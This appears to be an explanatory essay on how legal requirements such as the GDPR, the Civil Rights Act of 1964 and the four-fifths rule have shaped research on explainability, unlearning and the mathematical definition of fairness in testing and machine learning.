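# How legal requirements have redirected technical AI research

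## What does it mean for a law to redirect research, and how could anyone tell?

Law influences which problems AI researchers choose, as do curiosity, the data they can get, the benchmarks their peers compete on, and what companies and governments will pay for. After the US Congress banned employment discrimination in 1964, psychologists who designed tests began developing formulas to judge whether a test is fair to different groups. In Europe, a privacy law has given engineers a reason to study how to explain a model's decisions and how to remove a person's data from a model after training. Agencies that approve medical devices have had to decide whether an AI model may keep learning once hospitals use it, and developers build with those decisions in mind.

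In each of these cases, the law and the research are clearly related. It is harder to tell whether the law changed the field's research priorities, meaning what its researchers put their effort into, as seen in papers, grants, patents, benchmarks and software.

The privacy law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union adopted in April 2016 and has applied since May 2018. It governs what organisations may do with data about identifiable people, gives those people rights such as to see their data or have it erased, and enforces the rights with heavy fines.

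Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. Researchers might, for example, reward a model during training for answers that people judge honest and useful, test it for deceptive behaviour, or study its internal computations to find out how it reaches an answer. Law already affects these systems. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) gives the example of AI companies' usage policies, which forbid customers from using a model for unlawful ends. Legislators have also begun to write safety terms such as "human oversight" and "systemic risk" into law, so alignment researchers now have legal definitions to consider.

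### Which legal texts bind

A statute is a law that a legislature passes, such as the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. In the United States, a regulation is a rule that an agency writes under powers delegated by Congress. Such rules have legal effect, and the agency must normally publish a draft and take comments first (Congressional Research Service, *Agency Use of Guidance Documents*, 2021). In the EU, a regulation is itself legislation and applies in full in every member state, so the GDPR is closer to an American statute than to an American regulation. The EU also passes directives, which set a goal and leave each country to write its own law to reach it (European Union, *Types of legislation*).

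EU laws open with recitals, numbered passages in the preamble that give the reasons for the law. Recitals are not binding, and the European Union's *Joint Practical Guide*, a manual for drafters of these laws, forbids putting rules in them. Courts still use recitals to establish a law's purpose when its wording is ambiguous, as the official notes to the UK's *European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018* explain. *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* (Veale, Binns and Van Kleek, 2018) observes that the GDPR's explicit "right to an explanation" of an individual decision is in a recital, so its force depends heavily on regulators and the courts.

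Agency guidance is official advice on how an agency interprets the law or plans to enforce it. It is generally not legally binding, though American courts and lawyers disagree about whether some of it is. The European Commission says on its data protection web pages that only the text of the GDPR has legal force. Firms often follow guidance anyway. The Congressional Research Service reports the view that companies may feel pressure to comply even where the agency intended none. That pressure is understandable when the agency giving the advice also brings enforcement cases.

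Technical standards are voluntary specifications that experts agree on through a standards body, but EU law gives some of them a special status. Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, the Commission has asked two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on ten subjects, including human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Once the Commission has accepted such a "harmonised" standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means that the authorities must prove that its product breaks the law (European Commission, *General FAQ*). A voluntary standard can therefore determine, in practice, what engineers must measure to meet a legal requirement such as robustness. These standards are difficult to write while the science is unsettled. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti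 and Galisai, 2026) lists the random behaviour of AI systems and their dependence on data among the obstacles.

A court ruling binds the parties, and lower courts generally follow the rulings of higher ones. The Court of Justice of the EU has the final word on EU law. National courts send it questions, and its answers bind both the court that asked and other national courts facing a similar issue, according to its *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Rulings tend to come late. That case concerned what a credit scorer must tell people under the GDPR's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court answered in February 2025, almost seven years after the regulation began to apply, so anyone who started building explanation methods in 2018 had to guess what the phrase required.

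Whether a legal text is binding is a poor guide to how much it influences research. The right to an explanation comes from a GDPR recital, and the four-fifths rule, which machine-learning researchers later borrowed as a metric, comes from a US enforcement guideline. *Impact of Legal Requirements on Explainability in Machine Learning* (Bibal, Lognoul and colleagues, 2020) sorts European legal texts by how much they oblige a firm to explain: the main features behind a decision, all the features, the way the features combine, or the whole model. It then matches each level to machine-learning methods. Its examples for two of the four levels include the same set of guidelines on the GDPR, so the researchers were treating official advice as an engineering specification.

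### How law reaches the laboratory

Several routes lead from a legal text to a research group, and more than one is usually open at once.

- Firms that face liability pay for methods. An Austrian court found that the credit scorer Dun & Bradstreet Austria had broken the GDPR by failing to explain an automated assessment, which gave its competitors a reason to buy or build software that explains scores.
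- Grant calls adopt legal terms. StandICT.eu, a programme that has paid more than €7 million to over 900 European standards experts, planned a call on AI and harmonised standards.
- A legal threshold gives researchers a ready-made number. The four-fifths rule flags a hiring process when one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's, and a programmer can compute that ratio in one line.
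- A law opens or closes access to data. The GDPR restricts the use of data on race, religion and health, so a developer who wants to check a model for racial bias may lack the records that the check needs.
- Authors cite a law to motivate work they would have done anyway. A team with a fast algorithm for deleting training data can open its paper with the right to erasure, whatever first drew it to the problem.

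The StandICT money funds the writing of standards, which is different from funding research. *Position* (2025), a call for application-driven AI research, claims more broadly that funding bodies increasingly require engagement with people outside the field as a condition of support, and that concerns about data sovereignty are already shaping both regulation and funding.

Restricting access to data can also create research by giving researchers a new technical problem to work on. Developers often have no record of who belongs to which group, so Veale and colleagues promoted "exploratory fairness analysis", a search for suspicious patterns using only partial information about the people in the data.

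Some authors take their research agenda from the law. Veale and colleagues went through the GDPR's provisions and drew projects from them for their own field, human–computer interaction. The *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) expresses hope that a clear understanding of the legal possibilities will steer generative-AI research towards new designs. At a glance, though, a paper prompted by a legal provision looks much like a paper that only cites one in its introduction. Veale and colleagues also wrote that many researchers in their field were already building relevant technologies.

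### The world without the law

A law *redirects* research when it causes researchers to put a different share of their effort into some topic, measure or method than they would have if the law had never passed and everything else had been the same. The law's effect is the difference between those two shares. Counting papers gives an estimate of the actual share, but nobody can observe what the share would have been without the law, so disputes about whether a law caused a line of research are disputes about that second share.

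The definition uses shares because AI research has grown so fast that most topics have grown with it. For comparison, ITIF (2019), a US think tank, describes an energy study in which a 10% rise in fuel prices increased clean innovation by 10% and cut innovation in dirty technologies by 6%. The cause was a price rather than a law, but the fall in dirty innovation shows that effort had moved from one area to the other.

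A law can redirect research to different degrees. It might start a line of work, or speed up by a few years work that would have happened anyway. It might also change only the form of the work, such as which metric researchers report, and a count of papers by topic would miss that change.

Research can also change what the law requires. The GDPR often ties an organisation's duties to the available technology, as Veale and colleagues noted. If researchers make a new safeguard practical, the same legal text may come to require more. So when legal duties and research grow together, the research may have come first.

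### What the evidence can show

Timing is the easiest evidence to collect. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) maps the words that occur together in research papers, finds a shift towards explainable AI around 2018, and notes that the GDPR took effect that year. But the same analysis shows older, machine-centred interests starting to change around 2016, and by 2018 DARPA, the US military's research agency, was already funding a programme on explainable AI. Dates are more useful for ruling causes out, since a law cannot have prompted work that came before anyone proposed it. For the GDPR, the relevant date is 2012, when the European Commission proposed it. It was adopted four years later and applied from 2018, so researchers had plenty of time to anticipate it.

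Authors' statements about their motives are more direct evidence, but they are less reliable than they look. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) says in one sentence, with one reference, that debate over the right to an explanation "spurred a sprint of research" into explanation methods. Papers repeat claims like this until they look like established history. A stated motive shows that the author knew of the law and expected readers to find it a good reason. To show more, one would want drafts, grant applications or the author's earlier work.

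Publication counts show how much research there is on a topic. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) reports a search of a large preprint archive that found 810 papers on removing data from trained models, up to early December 2024. Only 20 came before 2016, the year the GDPR was adopted, but most of the growth came long after that, during the boom in generative AI. There were three such papers in 2017 and 428 in 2024, more than in all earlier years together. Of the 790 papers from 2016 onwards, 106, or about 13%, named the GDPR or the right to be forgotten in the abstract. The search did not cover full texts, so this is a minimum for how many papers mention the law. It sets no lower or upper limit on how many papers the law caused. Patent counts have a similar weakness, but ITIF observed that scholars of environmental policy often rely on them and on research spending for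 lack of better measures.

Comparing people whom a law covers with people whom it does not comes closer to estimating *s*₀. Suppose that firms under a new privacy law raise the share of their patents on privacy methods from 10% to 16%, while similar firms not covered by it raise theirs from 10% to 13%. The comparison suggests that three of the six points would have come anyway and that the law caused the other three. This inference holds only if the share would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the law. Studies of this general kind have found effects outside AI. Rozendaal and Vollebergh, in *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies*, followed carmaking patents firm by firm from 2000 to 2016 and found that fuel-economy and emission standards consistently pushed invention towards zero-emission technology. Economists have since tried patent comparisons on privacy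 law too.

In AI research, it is difficult to compare groups exposed to a law with groups that are not. The GDPR reaches organisations outside Europe that handle EU residents' data, and researchers in California and Berlin read the same papers. The comparison understates the law's effect if the supposedly unexposed group also responds to it, and overstates the effect if the law drives work abroad, because the same project then counts as both a loss at home and a gain elsewhere.

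Repeal is another way to test whether a law redirected research. If work declines sharply after a law is repealed, the law was probably sustaining it. If the work continues, we can conclude less, because the law may have started research that now has its own tools, courses and journals. Guidance should offer more of these tests than statutes, since agencies can withdraw it quickly. Changes to the GDPR may soon offer a partial test. In October 2026 the member states' governments agreed a negotiating position on changes to EU data protection rules, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The changes are still proposals, and White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments want to keep the existing definition of personal data. Much of the law's reach would therefore stay as it is.

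### When redirection helps and when it distorts

Economists have long argued about whether regulation is good for innovation, and ITIF (2011) described the two camps. In classical theory, compliance costs make firms move money away from innovation. Under the "Porter hypothesis", environmental, health and safety rules regularly induce innovation and may even make the regulated industry more competitive. That argument is mostly about the amount of innovation. A law that redirects research raises the different question of whether the new work is worth more than the work it replaced. The answer depends on what one wanted the work for.

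For laws on discrimination, privacy and medical devices, the natural standard for judging redirection is the law's own purpose, which recitals and court rulings often state. Redirection *helps* when the resulting methods and measurements serve that purpose better than the displaced work would have. It *distorts* when researchers work to satisfy the law's wording or numerical test, and the result serves the purpose less well than the displaced work would have. For alignment research, the standard is the field's own aim of getting better at making AI systems do what people intend and at checking the result.

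A single law, such as a duty to explain automated decisions, can produce both help and distortion. Bibal and colleagues give this duty two objectives: the person affected should be able to understand the decision and act on it, and the authority that hears a challenge should be able to review whether the decision was lawful. A tool that produces fluent explanations that do not match how the model reached its answer might satisfy a hurried compliance officer and would generate many papers, but it would be a distortion if it drew researchers away from more faithful methods. A plainer tool that let a refused borrower spot a wrong income figure would count as help, even if few researchers cited it.

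Both verdicts compare the new work with work that nobody did, so they have the same problem as *s*₀. Often the record can show only whether anyone used the methods for the law's intended purpose and whether the methods worked.

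## How did the Civil Rights Act of 1964 start the mathematical study of fairness?

The *Civil Rights Act* became US law on 2 July 1964. Title VI and Title VII of the Act led to scrutiny of standardised tests.

Title VI forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme, including any university, that receives federal money. It let the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare withdraw funds from states it found to be discriminating in higher education. A college that admitted students partly on a test score now had a legal reason to ask whether the score meant the same thing for Black and white applicants.

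Title VII covers employers and adds religion and sex to the list. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces it, publishes the amended text as *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*. One clause lets an employer act on the results of a professionally developed ability test, provided that the test is not "designed, intended or used to discriminate". Congress did not explain what it means to use a test to discriminate. The clause alone does not settle, for example, whether an employer is discriminating if Black applicants score lower on average but the score does predict how well people do the job. Black workers at a power plant soon sued under Title VII over intelligence tests, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*.

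Psychologists who worked on tests tried to supply the missing definition of fairness. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) traces their attempts, most of which date from 1966 to 1976, and compares them with the fairness metrics machine-learning researchers use today.

### Cleary's regression lines

T. Anne Cleary, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a test-maker, gave the first formal definition of test bias. Colleges used the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT) to predict applicants' grades. To do this, a statistician plots past students' grades against their scores and fits a straight line, the regression line. In *Test Bias*, Cleary (1966) called a test biased against a group if the line fitted to all students consistently predicts grades that are too low for that group's members, and biased in the group's favour if the predictions are consistently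 too high. Suppose the line predicts a grade average of 2.5 for anyone who scored 500. If Black students with that score average 2.8, the prediction is too low and the test is biased against them.

Let *A* be a person's group, *R* their test score and *Y* the outcome the test is meant to predict. Cleary's criterion requires that, for every score *r*, the average of *Y* among people with *R* = *r* is the same in every group.

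Cleary then checked the SAT at three racially integrated colleges, two in the east and one in the southwest. Data were hard to find because administrators overestimated how many Black students they had, some colleges had too few for the analysis, and most kept no record of race. At the first eastern college, two people independently sorted students by their identification photographs, a third settled the disagreements, and Cleary compared the result with a list from the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. She compared the Black students with white students in the same year and curriculum, and with a random sample of white students.

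The regression lines did not differ significantly at the two eastern colleges. They did at the southwestern college, where the common line predicted higher grades for Black students than they achieved. By Cleary's definition, the SAT was slightly biased in favour of Black students there. She cautioned that three colleges could not support a general conclusion. *Test Bias* (Temp, 1971) examined the same question using data from 13 integrated institutions. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that later, larger studies also found overprediction.

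Those results depend on treating college grades as accurate. If teachers grade Black students unfairly, a test that predicts those grades perfectly will still pass Cleary's check. Hutchinson and Mitchell raise the possibility that the SAT is biased, but less so than the grades.

### Fair tests and fair selection

Also in 1966, the psychologist Robert Guion proposed that unfair discrimination in hiring occurs when people with equal probabilities of success on the job have unequal probabilities of being hired. He recognized that this definition is hard to apply, because an employer can observe whether someone succeeded but not the probability that they would.

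In 1971 Robert Thorndike shifted attention from the test to its use. A test could satisfy Cleary's criterion and still leave a group with far fewer places than the number of its members who could do the work. Thorndike proposed that the number of people selected, divided by the number who would succeed, should be the same in every group. If 50% of one group and 80% of another would succeed, their selection rates should be in the ratio 50 to 80. The distinction between a test and its use became standard. Flaugher (1973), in *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection*, pointed out that someone could use a biased test fairly, or an unbiased test unfairly.

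Cleary's criterion concerns regression lines and Thorndike's concerns counts of people, so it is hard to tell whether they conflict. Richard Darlington answered this question in the same year by rewriting both as statements about correlations. A correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Darlington gave four answers to the question of how strongly a fair test score may correlate with group membership.

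| What fairness requires | ρ(*A*,*R*) must equal | If ρ(*A*,*Y*) = 0.2 and ρ(*R*,*Y*) = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Group is unrelated to outcome once the score is known (Cleary) | ρ(*A*,*Y*) ÷ ρ(*R*,*Y*) | 0.4 |
| Group is as strongly related to score as to outcome (Thorndike) | ρ(*A*,*Y*) | 0.2 |
| Group is unrelated to score once the outcome is known | ρ(*A*,*Y*) × ρ(*R*,*Y*) | 0.1 |
| Group is unrelated to score | 0 | 0 |

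The conflict follows from the middle column. Dividing by ρ(*R*,*Y*), leaving the number alone and multiplying by ρ(*R*,*Y*) give the same result only when ρ(*R*,*Y*) is 1, so that the test predicts perfectly, or when ρ(*A*,*Y*) is 0, so that the groups do not differ in outcome. Real tests are imperfect, and the dispute arose because the groups' average outcomes did differ. (The translation into correlations is itself an approximation. Hutchinson and Mitchell believe that it holds only when the three variables follow a joint normal distribution.)

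Cleary's criterion is also odd in that the worse a test predicts, the more strongly its scores must correlate with race to count as fair. If ρ(*R*,*Y*) fell to 0.1 in the example, the required correlation would be 2, which is impossible, so no test that predicts so weakly could meet the criterion. Thorndike's value always lies between Cleary's and the one in the third row. Darlington called it a compromise and warned that it might satisfy nobody.

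He proposed that institutions make the value judgment openly. An institution would decide how much predicted performance it was willing to give up to select more members of a disadvantaged group, express that as a number *k*, and choose the test that best served the combined goal. If *k* were zero, the institution would select by predicted performance alone.

### Equal opportunity for people who would succeed

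Two years later, in *Bias in Selection*, Nancy Cole of the American College Testing Program argued that people who would succeed if selected should have the same chance of selection whatever their group. Statisticians call this chance the true positive rate. Her criterion requires the probability that *R* > *c* given that *Y* > *y* to be equal across groups, where *R* is the score, *c* the group's cutoff, *Y* the outcome and *y* the level that counts as success.

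Cole compared the definitions on invented but realistic data, with 100 minority and 400 majority applicants competing for 100 places. In one case both groups followed the same regression line, so the test was unbiased in Cleary's sense, but the minority group averaged lower on both the test and the outcome. About 31% of minority applicants and 50% of majority applicants would have succeeded. Selecting by predicted performance gave places to 4.5% of the minority group and 23.9% of the majority. Under Thorndike's rule, the figures were 13.3% and 21.6%, and under Cole's rule they were 16.4% and about 21%.

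In another case, the lines differed in both slope and height. Selection by predicted performance then admitted no minority applicants, although 16% of them could have succeeded. Cole's rule admitted 17% of them.

Cole defended her rule partly by arguing that the institution should bear the consequences of a bad test. When a test predicts poorly for one group, predictions for its members bunch around the group's average. Few of them reach a high cutoff, so capable applicants lose places because the test is poor. Cole's rule requires the institution to admit more of the group's applicants until it finds a better test. In her examples, the rule moderately lowered the expected success rate among those selected, compared with choosing the applicants most likely to succeed. The two largest drops were from 88% to 81% and from 81% to 75%.

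A serious objection to Cole's rule is that it can treat two applicants with the same score and the same predicted performance differently because of their race. In the case with a shared regression line, it does so by setting the minority cutoff 0.83 standard deviations below the majority cutoff. Thorndike had already written that fairness to individuals with equal predictions and fairness to groups would always conflict.

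Also in 1973, Robert Linn described, without endorsing it, a criterion that reflects the selecting institution's perspective. It requires that the same share of selected people succeed in every group. This share is called the positive predictive value. In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick extended both ideas to the people who are rejected. One of their combined criteria adds to Cole's the requirement that people who would fail have the same chance of rejection in every group. The other adds to Linn's the requirement that the same share of rejected people would have failed in every group.

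### One set of decisions, several verdicts

Suppose a college receives 100 applications from each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 60 applicants would succeed if admitted. The college admits 60, of whom 48 succeed, so it rejects 12 who would have succeeded and admits 12 who fail. In group B, 30 would succeed. The college admits 30, of whom 18 succeed, so it again makes 12 errors of each kind.

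| Quantity that must be equal | Group A | Group B | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected ÷ would succeed (Thorndike) | 60/60 = 1 | 30/30 = 1 | Yes |
| Share of would-be successes selected (Cole) | 48/60 = 0.8 | 18/30 = 0.6 | No |
| Share of those selected who succeed (Linn) | 48/60 = 0.8 | 18/30 = 0.6 | No |
| Share of would-be failures rejected (added by Petersen and Novick) | 28/40 = 0.70 | 58/70 = 0.83 | No |
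| Share of those rejected who would fail (added by Petersen and Novick) | 28/40 = 0.70 | 58/70 = 0.83 | No |

Thorndike's criterion is met even though a capable applicant has a 60% chance of a place in group B and an 80% chance in group A. His ratio is Cole's rate divided by Linn's, so it stays at 1 if both rates are lower in group B by the same proportion.

The college could meet Cole's criterion by lowering the cutoff for group B until it admits 24 of the 30 capable applicants. If that requires admitting 45 people in total from group B, the true positive rate is 0.8 in both groups. But Thorndike's ratio for group B rises to 1.5, and Linn's share falls from 0.6 to 0.53, further from group A's 0.8.

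The new numbers also meet the stricter Cole-type condition, since the college now rejects 49 of group B's 70 would-be failures, or 70%, the same rate as in group A. Petersen and Novick had dismissed this combination as impractical, partly because they thought it required the same proportion of capable people in each group. Hutchinson and Mitchell call this a mistake, and the example supports them, since 60% of group A and 30% of group B are capable.

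### Why the work stopped

In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to fairness in selection, which opened with a long article by Petersen and Novick. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, research on quantitative definitions of test fairness then seems to have stopped.

The researchers had shown that their definitions conflicted, and several pointed out that more mathematics could not settle which to prefer. Linn wrote in 1976 that the models contained implicit values that needed explicit discussion. John Hunter and Frank Schmidt traced the definitions to rival ethical theories. Novick and Petersen thought the criteria obscured the real problem of finding a rational basis for compensating disadvantaged people, and they recommended directly weighing the social benefits and harms of each decision. Psychologists persuaded by these arguments had little reason to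 publish another formula.

A quarter of a century later, Cole and Zieky (2001), in *The New Faces of Fairness*, called the results of that burst of research "ultimately disappointing". The research had produced no agreed method for deciding whether a test is fair, and the profession's views of fairness often differed from the public's. Cole and Zieky also faulted their colleagues for doing little about the misuse of test scores, which many members of the public saw as the main problem.

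The definitions also gave employers little they could lawfully apply. In 1981 the US Employment Service began to rank each job applicant only against others of the same ethnic group, a practice known as race-norming. Percentiles computed this way have the same distribution in every group, so they meet Darlington's condition that score and group be unrelated. Congress banned the practice in 1991. Title VII, which had prompted much of the interest in fair testing, now forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Thorndike's and Cole's criteria usually require different cutoffs for different groups, so an American employer who set cutoffs to meet them today would usually break the law.

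Two lines of work survived. The first was Cleary's regression check, which became the profession's usual definition of predictive bias and still appeared in the 1999 edition of the main American standards for testing. The second was a way to check single questions rather than whole tests. A question shows *differential item functioning* if people of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their group. Janice Scheuneman published a similar definition in 1979. In practice, the test-maker compares how often people from each group with the same total score answer a question correctly. Someone then examines the questions that show a gap, and the test-maker may remove them.

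Test-makers could do this with data they already had, without following applicants into college or a job or deciding how many people from each group deserved a place. *ETS Contributions to the Quantitative Assessment of Item, Test, and Score Fairness* (Dorans, 2013) reviews several decades of such procedures at ETS alone. The method probably served the Act's purpose modestly, by removing questions that put one group at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to ability. It cannot detect a bias that affects every question equally, because the total score used to measure ability would have the same bias. Cleary and a colleague, Thomas Hilton, had run into this limit in the 1960s, when they studied the preliminary version of the SAT and concluded that if it discriminated, the cause was mostly the test as a whole and not particular questions.

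### The same formulas in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers began studying fairness in about 2011, and much of what they defined had already appeared in testing journals. A model's output corresponds to a test score, and Hutchinson and Mitchell matched the machine-learning criteria to the testing criteria one by one.

| Criterion in testing | Name in machine learning | How close the match is |
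|---|---|---|
| Guion, 1966 | Individual fairness | Special case |
| Darlington, 1971: score unrelated to group | Demographic parity, or independence | Same if the variables are jointly normal; otherwise weaker |
| Cole, 1973 | Equality of opportunity | Identical |
| Linn, 1973 | Predictive parity | Identical |
| Petersen and Novick, 1976: equal chances given the outcome | Equalised odds, or separation | Identical |
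| Petersen and Novick, 1976: equal outcomes given the decision | Sufficiency | Identical |

Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro introduced equality of opportunity to machine learning in 2016, 43 years after Cole. That year a public argument broke out over COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. Its critics and its makers relied on different fairness criteria, and computer scientists proved that an imperfect score cannot meet both kinds when the groups reoffend at different rates. Darlington had proved a version of this for correlations in 1971. However, Hutchinson and Mitchell knew of no direct counterpart to Thorndike's ratio in machine learning, and they found none for differential item functioning.

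Hutchinson and Mitchell connect the second wave to public concern about algorithms in criminal sentencing and policing. It did not follow a new civil rights statute. Civil rights law was in the background, but the return of the same formulas suggests that researchers will arrive at them whenever people argue about a score that predicts differently, or selects unequally, across groups.

### How much of the first wave was due to the Act?

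Hutchinson and Mitchell write in their introduction that legal questions about tests after the Act "stimulated a wealth of research". In their conclusion, they make the more guarded claim that federal legislation catalysed the definitions "in part", which fits the evidence better.

The first formal definitions of fairness appeared in 1966, two years after the Act, so the timing is consistent with the Act having prompted them. Some authors also wrote about the law directly. That year the psychologist Philip Ash published an article in *American Psychologist* on the Act's implications for psychological assessment in industry, and Guion published a paper on discriminatory hiring.

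Cleary, however, gave a different reason for the study that began the series. Her introduction says that a discrepancy in earlier research deserved investigation, and does not mention the Act. Several studies had found that the SAT predicted grades at Black colleges about as well as it did for white students elsewhere. But in 1963 Kenneth Clark and Lawrence Plotkin suggested that the test might not predict Black students' success at integrated colleges, after following students who entered such colleges between 1952 and 1956. ETS also had a wider interest in the subject. In the year of the Act, *Testing of Culturally Different Groups SAT* (Campbell, 1964) summarised the existing research for ETS and outlined a programme to fill the gaps.

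Illinois, as well as Congress, put legal pressure on employment tests. In 1964 an examiner for the state's fair employment commission found that Motorola had discriminated against Leon Myart, a Black applicant, partly because its five-minute screening test took no account of applicants' unequal backgrounds. The state's supreme court later found that Myart had passed the test, and did not rule on whether it was fair. Psychologists were already studying discrimination. *One Hundred Years of Discrimination Research in the Journal of Applied Psychology* (Colella, Hebl and King, 2017) found 508 articles on the topic in that journal and describes it as a persistent focus since the journal began.

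The civil rights movement could have produced both the Act and the research. The movement continued to press testers directly after the Act passed. The Association of Black Psychologists called for a moratorium on standardised tests in 1969, and the NAACP demanded one in 1974 for tests that had not been corrected for cultural bias. A comparison with psychologists in a country that had similar tests but no such law might separate the Act's effect from the movement's, but Hutchinson and Mitchell do not attempt one.

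On this evidence, ETS would probably have studied the SAT's accuracy for Black students without the Act, and Cleary's definition follows naturally from that work. There is a stronger case that the Act influenced the definitions of the 1970s. Thorndike, Cole and Linn were asking whom an employer or college should select, and federal law had made those decisions legally risky. The Act likely made their work happen sooner and increased the number of people doing it.

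By the 1980s, most psychologists had stopped proposing definitions of a fair test, although they had as much legal reason as ever to propose them. Titles VI and VII remained in force after 1976, and judges in the 1980s heard many cases about educational tests. In one of them, *Debra P. v. Turlington*, the initial ruling held that a high school graduation test violated the Civil Rights Act.

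## How did a rule of thumb from employment law become a machine-learning metric?

In 1978, the EEOC and three other US agencies published a simple check on hiring, the four-fifths rule, in their *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. The agencies generally regard it as evidence of discrimination if one group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who get the job, is below 80% of the highest group's. In 2014, a group of computer scientists turned this rule of thumb into a formula. Programmers then built the formula into free software, which developers now apply to decisions that the guidelines do not cover.

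### The doctrine behind the rule

Duke Power, the defendant in *Griggs*, used intelligence tests and high school diplomas to decide whom to hire, and both were strongly correlated with race. In 1971 the Supreme Court held that a requirement applied equally to everyone still violates Title VII if it disproportionately excludes a minority group and the employer cannot show that the business needs it. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination *disparate impact*, in contrast to *disparate treatment*, which means treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected attribute.

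*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) explains the three steps of a disparate impact case. The plaintiff first shows that a practice has a disparate effect on a protected group. The defendant can then justify the practice as a business necessity, for example by showing that a test predicts job performance. Even if the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can win by identifying an alternative that would meet the same business need with less disparate effect. The Supreme Court described this last step in 1975, and Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. Courts and agencies have applied similar tests to housing and credit.

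The four-fifths rule concerns only the first step, and the guidelines allow exceptions even there. A smaller gap may count as evidence if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged members of a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting programme has made one group's applicants atypical. The guidelines apply to employment decisions and do not cover discrimination by age or disability.

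Showing disparate impact statistically requires judgment that no ratio can replace. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) gives the example of a claim that New York hires too few women as firefighters in Brooklyn. Someone must decide whether to compare the firefighters with the population of Brooklyn or of the whole city, and some plaintiffs have lost because they chose too broad a population. Standard statistical tests can also disagree. In a San Francisco case, one side's expert found a significant disparity using a chi-square test, while the other side's found none using Fisher's exact test.

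### Three cases the ratio gets wrong

The guidelines' qualifications matter because the bare ratio can mislead in either direction.

| Selection rates in two groups | Ratio | Verdict at 80% | What the verdict misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 and 4 of 10 | 0.67 | Fails | The gap could easily be chance |
| 60% and 50%, with 50,000 applicants in each group | 0.83 | Passes | The gap is certainly not chance |
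| 98% and 90% | 0.92 | Passes | One group's rejection rate is five times the other's |

In the first case, if both groups had the same chance of selection, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 66% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. If the employer had hired one more person from the second group, the ratio would have been 0.83 and the employer would have passed.

In the second case, the employer selects 5,000 fewer people from one group than from the other. The gap is about 32 times its standard error, so chance cannot explain it. A program that computes only the ratio would report no problem, but an agency following the guidelines could still pursue this employer, because smaller differences may count when they are significant.

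The result in the third case depends on which outcome one counts. The employer rejects 2% of one group and 10% of the other, so the ratio of acceptance rates is about 0.92 (90/98), while the ratio of rejection rates is 0.2 (2/10). Watkins and colleagues point out that these two ratios generally differ for the same decisions. The choice between them matters most when nearly everyone succeeds, as when a bank renews its existing customers' credit cards.

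### Certifying and repairing data

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, brought the rule to a wide audience in computer science. Let *X* be the protected attribute, with 0 for the minority group and 1 for the majority. Let *Y* be everything else in the data and *C* the decision. By their definition, a data set has disparate impact if

Pr(*C* = yes | *X* = 0) ÷ Pr(*C* = yes | *X* = 1) ≤ 0.8.

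They knew this was a simplification. They wrote that disparate impact is not in itself illegal, because an employer can justify it, and that the Supreme Court had resisted any "rigid mathematical formula". In a footnote, they added that their definition ignores statistical significance.

Feldman and colleagues' main technical idea was a way to check for disparate impact without seeing the employer's algorithm, which may be a trade secret. If the data an algorithm uses contain no information about race, the algorithm cannot select by race, even indirectly. An outsider can therefore test the data by trying to predict race from them. Feldman and colleagues measured the prediction by its *balanced error rate*, the average of the error rates in the two groups, which is 50% for a coin toss.

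Suppose an algorithm selects 40% of the minority group and 50% of the majority, a ratio of exactly 0.8. Someone who knows only the decisions could guess that everyone selected is in the majority and everyone rejected is in the minority. The guess is wrong for 40% of the minority and 50% of the majority, so the balanced error rate is 45%, slightly better than the 50% expected from a coin toss. In general, if an algorithm has disparate impact and selects a share β of the minority group, guessing this way gives a balanced error rate of at most 1/2 − β/8. So if nobody can predict the group that well from the data, no algorithm that uses the data and selects that share of the minority can have disparate impact.

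The converse also holds. If someone can predict the group that well, they can select exactly the people predicted to be in the majority, and the result will have disparate impact. But this selection rule is deliberately biased, so a data set can fail the check even if the employer's own algorithm would pass the four-fifths rule.

The check has two further weaknesses. It becomes extremely strict when the employer selects few people. At β = 0.05 the limit is 49.4%, so the data pass only if predicting the group is almost impossible. The guarantee also assumes the best possible predictor, but Feldman and colleagues had to train an ordinary one, which might miss patterns that a better one would find. They were optimistic because advances in machine learning that make subtle discrimination easier also make it easier to detect.

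If the data fail, the employer can *repair* them. The procedure replaces each person's value on an attribute with the value at the same rank in a distribution halfway between the groups. In an invented example, women's SAT scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The repaired scores average 475 with a standard deviation of 75 in both groups. A man who scored 500 and a woman who scored 750 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both end up with 625. Everyone keeps their rank within their own group, and the score no longer gives any information about sex. The employer can also repair the scores only partially, to keep more of their predictive power.

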